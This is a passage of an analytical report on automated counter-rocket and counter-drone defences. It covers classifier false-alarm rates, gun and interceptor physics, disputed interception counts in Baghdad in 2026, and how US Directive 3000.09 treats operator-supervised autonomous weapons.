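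A destroyed target can look like a live one because its wreckage keeps moving. During a US Navy exercise in October 1989, a Phalanx gun hit a practice drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the shells struck another ship and killed an officer. The system had selected the correct target, but its test for ceasing fire had failed.

People can also order firing to stop. In the U.S. Army manual, "cease fire" ends the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, keep missiles already in flight from intercepting, but neither order affects shells that have already been fired.

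### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

Gates, no-fire sectors and inhibit votes are fixed rules that engineers write down, so testers can check what happens just inside and just outside each limit. If the system fires at the wrong object, investigators can usually find the rule that allowed it.

To build a trained classifier, engineers collect radar recordings or images and label each one as a drone, a bird or something else. They then run a program that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the classifier's answers match the labels. The classifier gives each new object a score, and people choose the score at which it counts as a drone. It can learn patterns that nobody could easily write as a rule, such as the outline of a drone against cloud. But nobody can read its limits from the code, and it may do badly on objects unlike those in its training data.

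In 2017, SIPRI found that most military systems that processed information automatically could detect only simple objects or events matching predefined criteria. Public descriptions of the LPWS still fit that finding, since they mention predicted impact points but no trained classifier. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the maker's page for the Phalanx, says that an infrared camera on the current version helps to "identify and confirm incoming threats" on land. RTX also describes control stations where operators can identify targets visually, so an operator viewing the images may do the confirming.

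Newer counter-drone systems advertise more automation, but their makers seldom specify which method they use:

- **Lattice**, from the American company Anduril, won the Army's competition for counter-drone fire control in October 2025, as Ames (2025), in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, announced. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force then chose it as common command software under an $87 million contract, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. It combines sensor data and supports detection, tracking, classification and engagement, and Janes, a defence publisher, adds that it will manage automated fire control. None of these accounts explains whether fixed rules or a trained model do the classifying.
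- **Edda** is a portable gun turret that the Pentagon is testing against drone swarms. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* calls it autonomous and driven by artificial intelligence, which could refer to recognising drones, aiming at them or both. The head of one of its suppliers said it had completed "a large number" of tests but gave no details, so the public cannot judge how well it selects targets.
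- **FAAD C2** is the Army's established command software for short-range air defence. Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, write that it still depends on manual steps to counter drones, and that operators must examine each radar track and activate each weapon themselves.

Grigoraș and Mușat argue that this is too slow against a swarm. They want trained software to help people identify hostile drones, with a person keeping final authority over identification. The system would then choose a weapon and keep engaging until it had stopped the drone, which they say would make this stage "completely free of human error". Their argument about speed is strong, because an operator who handles drones one at a time will eventually fall behind. Their claim about error is much weaker, because if the person wrongly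 identifies a friendly drone as hostile, the automatic stage will act on that mistake faster and leave less opportunity for anyone to notice it. The article contains no test results for such a system.

Engineers can use a trained classifier alongside the fixed rules. They can use it for the second test in the chain and still require a separate check for friendly aircraft and a full set of inhibits. The effect of the classifier's mistakes then depends on how many the other checks catch.

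### False alarms when hostile drones are rare

Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other tracks. Over some period, the radar follows one hostile drone and 1,000 harmless objects. On average, the classifier will correctly flag 0.99 hostile drones and wrongly flag 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 harmless objects. The share of its alarms that are right is

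0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) = 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

About ten of every eleven alarms are false, although the classifier classifies 99 per cent of objects correctly. This is because the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, is so low that even a small error rate among harmless tracks produces most of the alarms.

The same classifier would look far better on a test range. If testers flew equal numbers of hostile and harmless targets, 99 per cent of its alarms would be right. In a mass attack, with 100 hostile drones among 1,000 harmless tracks, 91 per cent would be right. Most days at most bases are quiet, though, and an alarm on a quiet day is much more likely to be false.

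For mortar rounds, the low base rate matters less because few harmless objects fly like them. If one harmless track in 100,000 passed the gates, 99 per cent of alarms would be right even with only one round for every 1,000 harmless tracks.

A second check can greatly increase the share of tracks flagged as hostile drones that are in fact hostile. Before any check, the odds that a given track is hostile are 1 to 1,000. The classifier flags a hostile drone 99 times as often as a harmless object, so an alarm raises the odds to 99 to 1,000. If a second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 99 again, to 9,801 to 1,000. About 91 per cent of the tracks that both checks flag are then hostile. However, the system misses 2 per cent of hostile drones instead of 1 per cent, because either check can prevent a shot.

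The two checks are independent only if, when the first wrongly flags a harmless object, the second is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. This condition is hard to meet. The table shows what happens when it is not met, assuming that the two checks together still catch 98 per cent of hostile drones.

| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left per 1,000 harmless tracks | Share of alarms that are right |
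|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 49% |
| 50% | 5 | 16% |
| 100% | 10 | 9% |

A second check that repeats a tenth of the first check's false alarms still removes the other nine tenths. But it leaves ten times as many false alarms as an independent check would, so about half of the remaining alarms are false instead of one in eleven.

Several tests can fail for the same reason. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures may both mistake the same kind of bird for a drone. An electrical fault can disable an aircraft's IFF and ADS-B together. If the software confuses two nearby objects, it may attach a friendly reply to the wrong track, and the later tests will repeat the error.

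Designers can reduce this problem by choosing checks that use different evidence. A camera may show that a small, slow object on the radar is a bird, and a call to the unit that flies the base's own drones may show that a drone sending no signal is one of theirs. But these checks take time, and a crew may have to skip them when several drones arrive together.

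## How the interceptors work: guns, missiles, interceptor drones, lasers and microwaves

Once the software has selected a target and no inhibit blocks the shot, a weapon has to stop the target before it reaches the base. The LPWS gun fires hundreds of small shells into the target's path. Missiles, interceptor drones, lasers and microwaves each avoid some of the gun's limits but have others of their own.

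### Aiming the gun

A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun must aim where the target will be. Suppose a drone crosses in front of the gun at 50 m/s, 1,000 m away, and a shell averages 800 m/s over that distance. The shell needs 1.25 seconds, during which the drone moves about 63 m, so the gun must aim about 63 m ahead of it, a distance called the lead. If the estimate of the drone's speed is wrong by 1 m/s, the shells arrive 1.25 m off, which is enough to miss a small drone.

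A shell's flight time depends on where it meets an approaching target, and that meeting point depends on the flight time. The software can solve this by repeating the calculation. For a mortar round 1,500 m away that is approaching at 250 m/s, it might start with the time a shell needs to cover the full 1,500 m, which is 1.88 seconds. By then the round would be 1,031 m away, and a shell covers that distance in 1.29 seconds. After a few more repetitions, the calculation converges on a flight time of 1.43 seconds and a meeting point 1,143 m from the gun.

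The software also has to allow for gravity, which pulls a shell down by about 8 m in 1.25 seconds. Against a drone in level flight, the gun aims that much higher. Gravity pulls a mortar round down by nearly the same amount in that time, so the gun needs almost no correction against it.

Even a correctly calculated shot can miss because of wind, a worn barrel or a slight misalignment between radar and gun. The naval Phalanx corrects for this with what FAS describes as a closed-loop system. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells, and its software turns the gun to close the gap. If the shells pass 3 m to the left of a target 1,000 m away, the gun turns right by 3 milliradians, or about a sixth of a degree. The War Zone's *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* reports that the land version has different software but a similar tracking radar,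 so it probably corrects its aim in much the same way.

The radar cannot measure a miss until the first shells reach the target, which takes 1.25 seconds at 1,000 m. At 75 shells a second, the gun fires about 94 shells before the first correction, nearly a third of a 300-round burst. The software also cannot predict the error caused by a target that turns while the shells are in the air. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) rates the naval gun's capability against manoeuvring targets as limited.

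The gun aims and corrects its fire automatically in every mode, since no person could do either fast enough. The operator who certifies the target in Kenney's account controls whether the gun fires, but not where the shells go.

The Army is now adding automatic aiming to smaller guns. In April 2026, engineers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland tested software that aims a remotely operated gun at drones while the vehicle carrying it is moving. Barth (2026), in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, reports that the gun destroyed drones but doesn't say how many it fired at or how many shots it needed.

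### The chance that a burst hits

The U.S. Navy's Phalanx fact sheet, *MK 15* (2021), lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds for the naval gun, enough for about 21 seconds of firing. The War Zone estimates that the land version can carry out five to nine engagements before reloading. If its magazine is the same size, each engagement uses roughly 170 to 310 rounds.

The gun needs so many shells because the target is small and the shells spread out. An 81 mm mortar round seen from the front is only 8 cm wide. Northrop Grumman's *20mm x 102mm Advanced Ammunition* (2023) reports that M940 shells, which the LPWS fires, pass an average of 38 cm from the centre of the group at 500 m and 76 cm at 1,000 m.

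Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a tutorial from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a formula for the chance that one well-aimed shot hits:

p = 1 − e^(−R² ÷ 2σ²)

Here R is how close the shell must pass to the target's centre to touch it, and σ is the typical spread in each direction, about 0.61 m for the M940 at 1,000 m. The formula gives about 0.3 per cent for an 81 mm mortar round and 0.7 per cent for a 120 mm round, so 0.5 per cent (p = 0.005) is a reasonable value for illustration.

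If every shell has the same chance p, and each hit or miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n shells hits is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 300-round burst, P = 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.78. Doubling the burst to 600 rounds raises P to 0.95. But the longer burst takes eight seconds, as long as a mortar round falling at 250 m/s spends within 2,000 m of the gun.

Distance has a larger effect. When the target is twice as far away, the shells spread over four times the area, so each shell's chance of hitting falls to about a quarter.

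| Distance to target | Chance per shell | Chance that a 300-round burst hits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 m | 0.5% | 78% |
| 2,000 m | 0.125% | 31% |

A mortar round comes 1,000 m closer in four seconds, so the last shells in a burst have a much better chance of hitting it than the first.

### Why a shared aiming error matters

All these figures assume that the gun aims at exactly the right point and that the shells miss independently. Washburn distinguishes dispersion, which varies from shell to shell, from bias, which is common to the whole burst and can arise, for example, when the radar has the target's position slightly wrong. If the bias is large and the dispersion is small, the shells form a tight group in the wrong place and all miss for the same reason.

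Suppose the aim is good in half of all bursts, giving each shell a 1 per cent chance, and so poor in the other half that no shell can hit. The average chance per shell is still 0.5 per cent. But the chance that a burst hits is now

½ × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) + ½ × 0 = 0.48

This is 48 per cent instead of 78. A well-aimed burst often hits more than once, but the extra hits add little and don't make up for the badly aimed bursts that miss. For a given average chance per shell, any variation in aim from burst to burst makes the true figure lower than the simple formula gives.

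Closed-loop correction reduces the bias during the burst. Designers can also make the shells spread more widely. According to the National Research Council, the naval gun does this to compensate for pointing errors. The table shows the trade-off for a 300-round burst at 1,000 m, with the same target size as before.

| Typical spread of shells | Aim exactly right | Aim 2 m off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 78% | under 1% |
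| 1.4 m | 24% | 10% |

Spreading the shells greatly reduces the chance of a hit when the burst is aimed perfectly, but gives some chance of a hit when it is aimed poorly. Which is better depends on how large the aiming errors usually are, and testers cannot measure that from one burst. If the aiming error barely changes from shell to shell, a burst of 300 shells is closer to one trial of the aim than to 300. *Estimation of Aim-Error Correlation, Aiming Dispersion, and Ballistic Dispersion*, a study of rapid-fire guns, found that when successive aiming errors are highly correlated, their size is "virtually impossible to estimate from a single burst".

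### What the shell does if it hits or misses

General Dynamics' *20mm M940 MPT-SD* (2021) describes a shell with an incendiary charge in the nose, a hardened steel body holding high explosive and more incendiary, a tracer that makes the shell visible, and a self-destruct feature. Fenix Insight's *M940 MPT-SD* describes the shell as pyrotechnically initiated, meaning a burning compound sets off the explosive. A short delay after impact lets the shell enter the target before bursting into large fragments.

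The aim against a mortar round or rocket is to detonate the warhead in the air. A hit on a drone's engine or warhead may stop it, but a hole in a wing may not. P is the chance of a hit, so the chance of stopping the target is somewhat lower.

Even in a successful engagement, nearly all the shells miss, and these must self-destruct before they reach the ground. In a common design, the tracer also acts as the timer. It burns from the base of the shell towards the explosive and sets it off on reaching it. Northrop Grumman's brochure lists a tracer time of at least 3.8 seconds for the M940, but no self-destruct time.

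Kenney writes that the shells explode "at a certain altitude", which would depend on the angle of fire if a timer triggers them. Suppose a shell travels 2,300 m in four seconds before it explodes. Fired at 30° above the horizontal, it would explode more than 1,000 m up. Fired at 2°, it would rise only about 80 m without gravity, and gravity would pull it down by nearly as much, so it might hit the ground first. Low angles are more likely against drones, which can fly much lower than a mortar round at the same distance. Some shells may also fail to self-destruct at any angle.

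The Army gave up some performance for this safety feature. According to The War Zone, the Navy's dense armour-piercing rounds reach further and need less time on a target.

### Airburst shells

Larger guns can use fewer shells by making each one cover more of the sky. Germany's MANTIS fires 35 mm airburst shells, each of which releases a cloud of metal pellets just in front of the target. Coils at the muzzle measure each shell's speed as it leaves, according to Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Ahead Air Burst ammunition*. The fire-control computer uses that speed to correct the release time, and a signal through the coils then sets the shell's fuze.

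The shell ejects 152 tungsten pellets of 3.3 g each about 20 m ahead of the target, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Germany Orders MANTIS C-RAM Base Defense Systems*. Timing matters because the pellet cloud must be wide enough to allow for aiming errors but dense enough to hit. At 1,000 m, a shell flying 1 per cent faster than expected would eject its pellets 10 m too far forward if the computer did not correct for the speed, using up half the 20 m margin.

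Army Technology reports that MANTIS fires bursts of 24 shells at 1,000 rounds a minute. A burst takes about 1.4 seconds and releases 3,648 pellets. For it to match the 300-round burst's 78 per cent chance of success, each 35 mm shell needs a 6 per cent chance, twelve times that of a 20 mm shell. That is more plausible because each shell releases a cloud of pellets. The crew also learns the result sooner than with the longer burst. But if the radar gets the target's position wrong, the error still affects all 24 shells.

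These shells must also end their flight safely. A related 35 mm round self-destructs after flying for 8.2 seconds, or about 5 km, according to Rheinmetall's *ABM KETF 35x228 PMD330*.

MANTIS has no combat record in German service to show whether its design works better. Fiorenza reports in *Slovakia receives MANTIS C-RAM system from Germany* that Germany deployed it only once, to Mali at the end of 2017, without its guns. Germany gave both of its systems to Slovakia in 2023.

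### Missiles

A guided missile can correct its path until the last moment, so it can reach further than a gun and follow a target that turns. After launch, the missile flies towards a predicted meeting point, then uses its own sensor, called a seeker, to home in. The usual guidance rule is proportional navigation:

missile's turn rate = N × turn rate of the line of sight

The line of sight is the direction from the missile to the target. If it stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile can fly straight. If the line of sight rotates by 1° a second and N is 4, the missile turns by 4° a second until the rotation stops. Many missiles also have a proximity fuze, which detonates the warhead near the target, so they do not need a direct hit.

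The National Research Council describes two naval missiles that show the main design choices. The Sea Sparrow homes in on radar energy reflected from the target, so the ship's radar has to illuminate the target for the whole flight. It worked best at ranges of 1.5 to 6.5 km, which it covered in 6 to 25 seconds. The smaller Rolling Airframe Missile finds a target by its radio emissions or its heat and needs no help from the ship after launch. Its best range was 0.8 to 5 km. A missile needs some distance to accelerate and turn, so guns have to cover the last few hundred metres.

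The council describes the Sea Sparrow's fire control as automatic and "manned only to intervene", which makes it operator-supervised. Intervening is harder after launch. The crew can cut off a Sea Sparrow's guidance by switching off the radar that illuminates the target, but they can't do this with a missile that guides itself.

The council also records that the Sea Sparrow hit non-manoeuvring missiles in exercises. It does not give the number of attempts, so these hits show only that interception was possible.

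Supply is currently the main constraint. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that the United States was running short of interceptor missiles in late July 2026, as Iran attacked with a mix of drones and ballistic missiles. *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that US forces had used about two thirds of their stock of certain interceptors by 1 August. Firing two missiles at a target, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping it, raises the overall chance to 96 per cent but uses up the stock twice as fast, and replacing the missiles could take years.

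### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a cheaper and slower alternative to a missile. A radar detects the target, the interceptor takes off and flies towards it, and a pilot or onboard software uses a camera or other sensor to guide the final approach. Some interceptors ram the target and others capture it.

Suppose a radar detects an attack drone 4 km away, flying towards the base at 50 m/s. If the interceptor takes off ten seconds later and flies at 80 m/s, the two meet about 27 seconds after take-off, a little over 2 km from the base. If the interceptor misses, it can turn and chase the drone. If it is 300 m behind after the turn, it needs another ten seconds to catch up, and by then the drone is 500 m closer to the base. The interceptor could not catch a mortar round after a miss, because the round flies several times as fast as the drone.

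Makers differ in how much of this they automate, and one company sells all three versions. Terrill describes the Guardian interceptors from Powerus, an American start-up:

- **Guardian 1** follows Ukrainian designs, and a pilot flies it by hand.
- **Guardian 2** launches towards a drone that a radar has detected, but a person still has to steer the final attack.
- **Guardian 3**, which the company announced in October 2026 as fully autonomous, launches on a cue from the radar, then finds and strikes the target with onboard software.

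The company's president, Brett Velicovich, told Terrill that most Ukrainian interceptors are still manually controlled, which works because Ukraine has entire brigades of experienced pilots. Other countries' lack of such pilots explains the demand for automation, but it is not evidence that the software can match a good pilot. His account also leaves open whether a person must approve the target before Guardian 3 takes off. The system would be fully automatic in the sense that matters for weapons policy unless that approval is required, in which case only the flight and the attack would be automatic.

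The US has tested interceptors called Bumblebee, Perseus and Merops, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2026). In June 2026, SOFX, a military news site, reported that Ukraine had developed interceptors that can identify and shoot down Shahed attack drones autonomously.

The American company Fortem has announced a more specific result. In its test, five DroneHunter interceptors captured five incoming drones, and the company's SkyDome software planned and coordinated the interceptions "without any human involvement", according to Chomsky, in *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*. The targets flew pre-programmed missions, and Fortem counted the captures itself. The true success rate could be much lower than 100 per cent, because a system that stopped each drone only 55 per cent of the time would still stop all five in about one test in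 twenty. The announcement also does not mention any harmless aircraft that the software had to leave alone.

### Lasers

A laser weapon heats a small part of the target until a component fails, such as a wing, motor or sensor. A radar first points the laser's camera at the target. The camera then tracks the target closely enough for mirrors to hold the beam on one spot. The light arrives almost instantly, so the software doesn't have to aim ahead of the target to allow for the beam's flight time, and a miss leaves no shell in the air.

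A laser's effect depends on power density, which is the beam's power divided by the area of the spot. A 20 kW laser focused on a spot 10 cm wide covers 78.5 cm² and delivers 20,000 ÷ 78.5 = 255 W/cm². If the spot is ten times wider, its area is a hundred times larger and the power density falls to about 2.5 W/cm². Beams spread with distance, and turbulent air and vibration blur them more, so a laser that burns through a drone at one distance may only warm it at a longer one.

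The beam also has to stay on the spot long enough, which is the dwell time. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks* (2021), a mathematical study of lasers as a defence for vehicles, uses a simple model in which the spot heats up in proportion to the energy it has absorbed. For a steady beam, the temperature rise is

ΔT = (1 − r) × I × t ÷ (c × ρ × h)

Here I is the power density, t the dwell time and r the share of light that the surface reflects. The other terms are the material's heat capacity c, its density ρ and its thickness h. With the study's values for an aluminium shell that reflects 30 per cent of the light, the 20 kW beam would need these times to bring the metal to its melting point:

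| Spot width | Power density | Aluminium 1 mm thick | Aluminium 1 cm thick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 255 W/cm² | 0.9 s | 9 s |
| 1 m | 2.5 W/cm² | 87 s | 15 min |

The model leaves out heat lost to the air and the surrounding metal, so the target might never melt with the wider spot. The table also shows why small drones are easier targets than mortar rounds, which have thick steel walls and stay in range for only a few seconds. If the beam wanders or the target spins, the heat spreads over a larger area and the required dwell time increases.

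Published ranges for lasers are similar to the gun's or somewhat longer. Al Defaiya's *MBDA Laser Demonstrator’s Air Defense Capabilities* (2012) reported that a 40 kW German demonstrator "successfully acted on airborne targets" at more than 2,000 m in 2012. The manufacturer assessed its own results, and the phrase does not make clear whether the laser destroyed the targets. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* suggests that a laser version of the Phalanx could reach about three times as far as the gun, but lists fog and limited stopping power among the unsolved problems.

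US forces in Iraq were using ground-based lasers and handheld jammers against drones by 2021. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), one purpose was to avoid firing projectiles that could hurt people on the ground. A laser beam that misses continues into the sky and may reach an aircraft, so laser systems restrict where the beam can point.

The laser tracks the target and holds its beam on it automatically. In the system Westman describes, a person still decides on each shot and presses the fire button. Because a laser must keep its beam on one target at a time, a successful test against a single drone is weak evidence of how it would perform against a group.

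### Microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon sends out short, intense pulses of radio energy. The pulses create currents in a drone's wiring, which can restart its computer or burn out its components. A jammer only blocks the radio signals a drone receives, so it may not stop a drone that can fly without them. Microwaves can stop such a drone because they act directly on its electronics.

A microwave weapon follows similar steps to a laser, but its beam is much wider. A beam 10° across is about 87 m wide at 500 m, so it needs less precise aim than a laser and can affect several drones at once. This spread also limits its range. At 1,000 m, the same energy covers four times the area as at 500 m, so the power density is a quarter as high. Range also depends on the target, because drones with metal casings or short wires pick up less energy. An ordinary mortar round with a mechanical fuze has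 no electronics to disrupt.

The software can point the antenna and time the pulses automatically. As with the other weapons, either a person or the system can give the order to fire. That decision is harder with a wide beam, because identifying a hostile drone is not enough if the pulse will also reach a friendly drone flying beside it.

Success can also be hard to judge. A drone with a failed computer may glide for some distance before it falls, and its warhead may still be live. Testers therefore need to specify whether success means that the drone lost control, that it fell outside the defended area, or that nothing exploded.

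### Interception rates before 2026

An interception rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and published accounts of C-RAM often leave out the number of attempts. The programme office itself counted the 100 intercepts in Iraq by March 2008. Rider describes the first of them as disabling a mortar round and preventing damage on the ground, which is a useful definition of success. But he doesn't say how many rounds the gun engaged, so readers cannot calculate a rate from his article. Engagements that the system aborted to protect aircraft are failures for people under the incoming round, but testers who want to know how well the gun shoots would not count them as failures.

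A writer for The War Zone had heard figures between 60 and 80 per cent for the gun's success rate, but wrote that the true rate was unclear. The article does not say who calculated the figures, or whether they are percentages of all rounds fired at a base, of those that threatened it, or of those the gun engaged.

A gun's success rate can depend heavily on whether it counts rockets that were going to miss. In August 2021, attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal. According to Pentagon figures reported by Defense Daily, the LPWS gun shot down one rocket, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without hurting anyone. The gun stopped one of five rockets, or 20 per cent. If the software correctly did not engage the three that were going to miss, the gun stopped one of two, or 50 per cent. Neither percentage is reliable with so few rockets.

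A success rate that counts only threats to the base can also omit harm to people nearby. In November 2020, attackers fired seven rockets towards the US embassy in Baghdad. Some killed a child and wounded other civilians outside the Green Zone, the fortified district around the embassy. Those rockets would not count as failures for a gun protecting only the embassy.

A military spokesman confirmed to Stars and Stripes that the same embassy's C-RAM gun shot down an armed drone on 6 July 2021. This is an early example of C-RAM use against drones, but it is a single success with no count of other attempts.

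### Baghdad in 2026

After the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Iran-backed militias repeatedly attacked the embassy with rockets and drones. Reporters in the city saw the C-RAM gun in action, but their accounts are not enough to establish a reliable interception rate.

The first attack of the war on the embassy came on the evening of 7 March. Security sources told AFP that air defences had intercepted the rockets, according to Channels TV's *Rocket Attack Intercepted Over US Embassy In Baghdad* (2026). The Jerusalem Post, apparently describing the same attack, reported a senior Iraqi official as saying that C-RAM had brought down one rocket and that none had landed inside the embassy. But Iraqi security had earlier said that a missile landed on the embassy's helicopter pad, according to AP's *Baghdad US Embassy Strike Foiled by Air Defenses* (2026). The accounts conflict on whether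 any rocket or missile got through the defences, and a success rate can't be calculated without knowing that.

About a week later, an attack hit the C-RAM system itself. Misbar (2026), an Arabic fact-checking organisation, matched landmarks in footage of the strike to the gun's position near the embassy's southern building. A second video showed partial damage to the system and a destroyed radar dome. Damage to a gun or its radar weakens the defence against the next attack, which a count of intercepted drones would not show.

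The most detailed count comes from the early hours of 17 March. Nazeh and Rasheed (2026), in *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say*, report that a Reuters witness saw at least three drones heading for the embassy. C-RAM shot down two of the three, or 67 per cent, and the third struck inside the compound. The article also cites Iraqi security sources, who said the attackers had launched at least five drones as well as rockets. If the gun stopped only those two, it stopped at most 40 per cent of the drones launched. Any drones the witness did not see may have crashed on the way or never come within the gun's reach.

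*Drone, rocket attack targets US embassy in Baghdad* (AFP, 2026) quotes a security official who counted three drones and four rockets, with "at least one drone crashing inside". "Crashing" could mean that the drone reached its target undamaged or that it fell there after the gun hit it, so one observer could count it as a successful attack and another as an interception. The witness's count does not include the rockets.

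Later the same day, at least three more drones targeted a US diplomatic facility near Baghdad's airport and activated its C-RAM systems (Rasheed, 2026, *Rocket and drone attacks resume on US embassy and diplomatic facility*). The security sources mentioned no immediate casualties or damage, but did not say whether the guns had hit anything.

None of these counts includes people hurt by the defence. Airwars records a police official's account that debris from a drone intercepted by Iraqi air defences injured a civilian near the Green Zone on 30 March. It also records another account that munitions fired by the embassy's defences caused injuries in the same district.

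Reports from later in the year are even less specific about the weapon. On 21 July, air defences shot down four drones at the US consulate in Erbil, northern Iraq, according to Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026). Its single anonymous security source named neither the weapon nor the number of drones launched. Mahmoud (2026) reported in *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* that defenders brought down an unidentified drone near the Green Zone on 27 October. Adding such reports together would overstate how well the defence works if drones shot down in the open attract more attention than misses that nobody sees.

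## The human operator and the rules on autonomy

During an attack, the main decision left to a C-RAM crew is whether the gun may fire at a particular object. How much that decision protects bystanders depends on what the crew can see, how long it has to decide, and what the gun does if nobody responds.

### What the crew decides

Once an attack begins, the crew works within limits that commanders set beforehand. According to Kenney, an operator certifies each target before the American gun fires. The operator has only seconds to judge a falling mortar round, and can probably do little more than check that the software's answer makes sense and that no friendly aircraft is close.

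Accounts of these guns differ on how much they do without a human operator. The naval Phalanx can complete an engagement without one. The Army's version, the LPWS, has different software, and public descriptions do not establish whether it kept a fully automatic mode or whether crews have used one on land. Kenney's account is more direct evidence about the LPWS than the naval gun's design is.

The US Navy's Sea Sparrow missile, whose crew is there only to intervene, is a clearer example of an automatic mode. If the operator does nothing, a gun that needs approval does not fire and the round may hit the base, whereas an automatic weapon fires, possibly at a friendly target.

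A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose an operator takes four seconds on average to judge a mortar round and press a button, and that these times follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. As calculated earlier, the gun must fire within about 5.5 seconds after the round comes within 2,000 m. Suppose also that an automatic gun fires after two seconds.

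| | Crew first sees the round at 2,000 m | Crew sees it five seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves a shot in time | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Operator stops an automatic gun in time | 9% | 98% |

Five seconds of extra warning makes far more difference than slightly faster reactions would, but the crew then has to decide using a less accurate prediction of where the round will land.

### What US policy requires

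The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on these weapons and classifies them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and identify them and decide when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

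An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type of target. Approving six drones already on the screen would therefore fit the semi-autonomous category, but approving any drone of a certain model that appears that night would not. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay in Just Security, points out that the rule leaves unclear whether approval of a tank formation still covers each tank if the formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives. A crew that has approved a group of drones could face the same problem if the group splits up among other aircraft.

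Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Base defence has an exception. A system does not need this senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises it;
- it selects and engages materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people;
- it provides local defence against attacks that are time-critical (too fast for a slower response) or saturating (too many at once);
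- it protects an installation with people in it.

The table applies the rules to some possible arrangements at a base.

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each target, and the gun has no autonomous mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun engages incoming rounds by itself while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised | No, if it meets the other conditions |
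| Gun engages incoming rounds by itself and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer selects drones by itself and applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Autonomous | No |

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for this purpose, even if its crew normally approves every shot. This matters because armies often use less autonomy than a weapon allows. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The company markets it with a human on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A commander could remove that approval step without changing the hardware, so a test in which a person approves each target is weak evidence of how the same weapon would perform in automatic mode.

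An exempt system must still have good controls and trained operators, and it must go through realistic testing and a legal review. Officials are also supposed to document why it is exempt. But it skips some checks that three senior officials make on other systems. Before development, they must verify that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they must verify that the controls, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement.

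The directive tries to prevent "unintended engagements", a term that is also narrower than harm to bystanders. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and includes collateral damage only beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Firing at a friendly jet would count, but injuring one villager with debris from a correctly destroyed rocket might not. A test report could therefore record no unintended engagements even if the system had hurt someone.

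Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the exception. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### How the exception changed in 2023

The exception dates from the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The later version kept its purpose but changed several terms.

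| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Permitted targets | Any target except humans | Materiel targets |
| Bases covered | Static defence of manned installations | Installations with personnel, including networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Vehicles and ships covered | Onboard defence of manned platforms | Also networked defence, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
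| What testing should achieve | "Ensure" that systems work as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |

An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the update "a clarification, not a major change". That is fair for a gun inside the fence, but under the networked wording a weapon can now also qualify when it is several kilometres from the base it protects, perhaps among people the base's planners know little about.

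The change from "humans" to "materiel" may matter less than it seems, because aircraft are equipment and "materiel" does not clearly exclude crewed ones. Under either version, a system that mistook a helicopter for a drone would be aiming at a machine and could kill the people inside.

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic aim than "ensure", because no test can guarantee that a weapon will work as expected. The 2023 text adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It sets no numerical limit, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a threshold, testers can measure a failure rate and still not know whether the system has passed.

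### Whether a supervisor can catch a mistake

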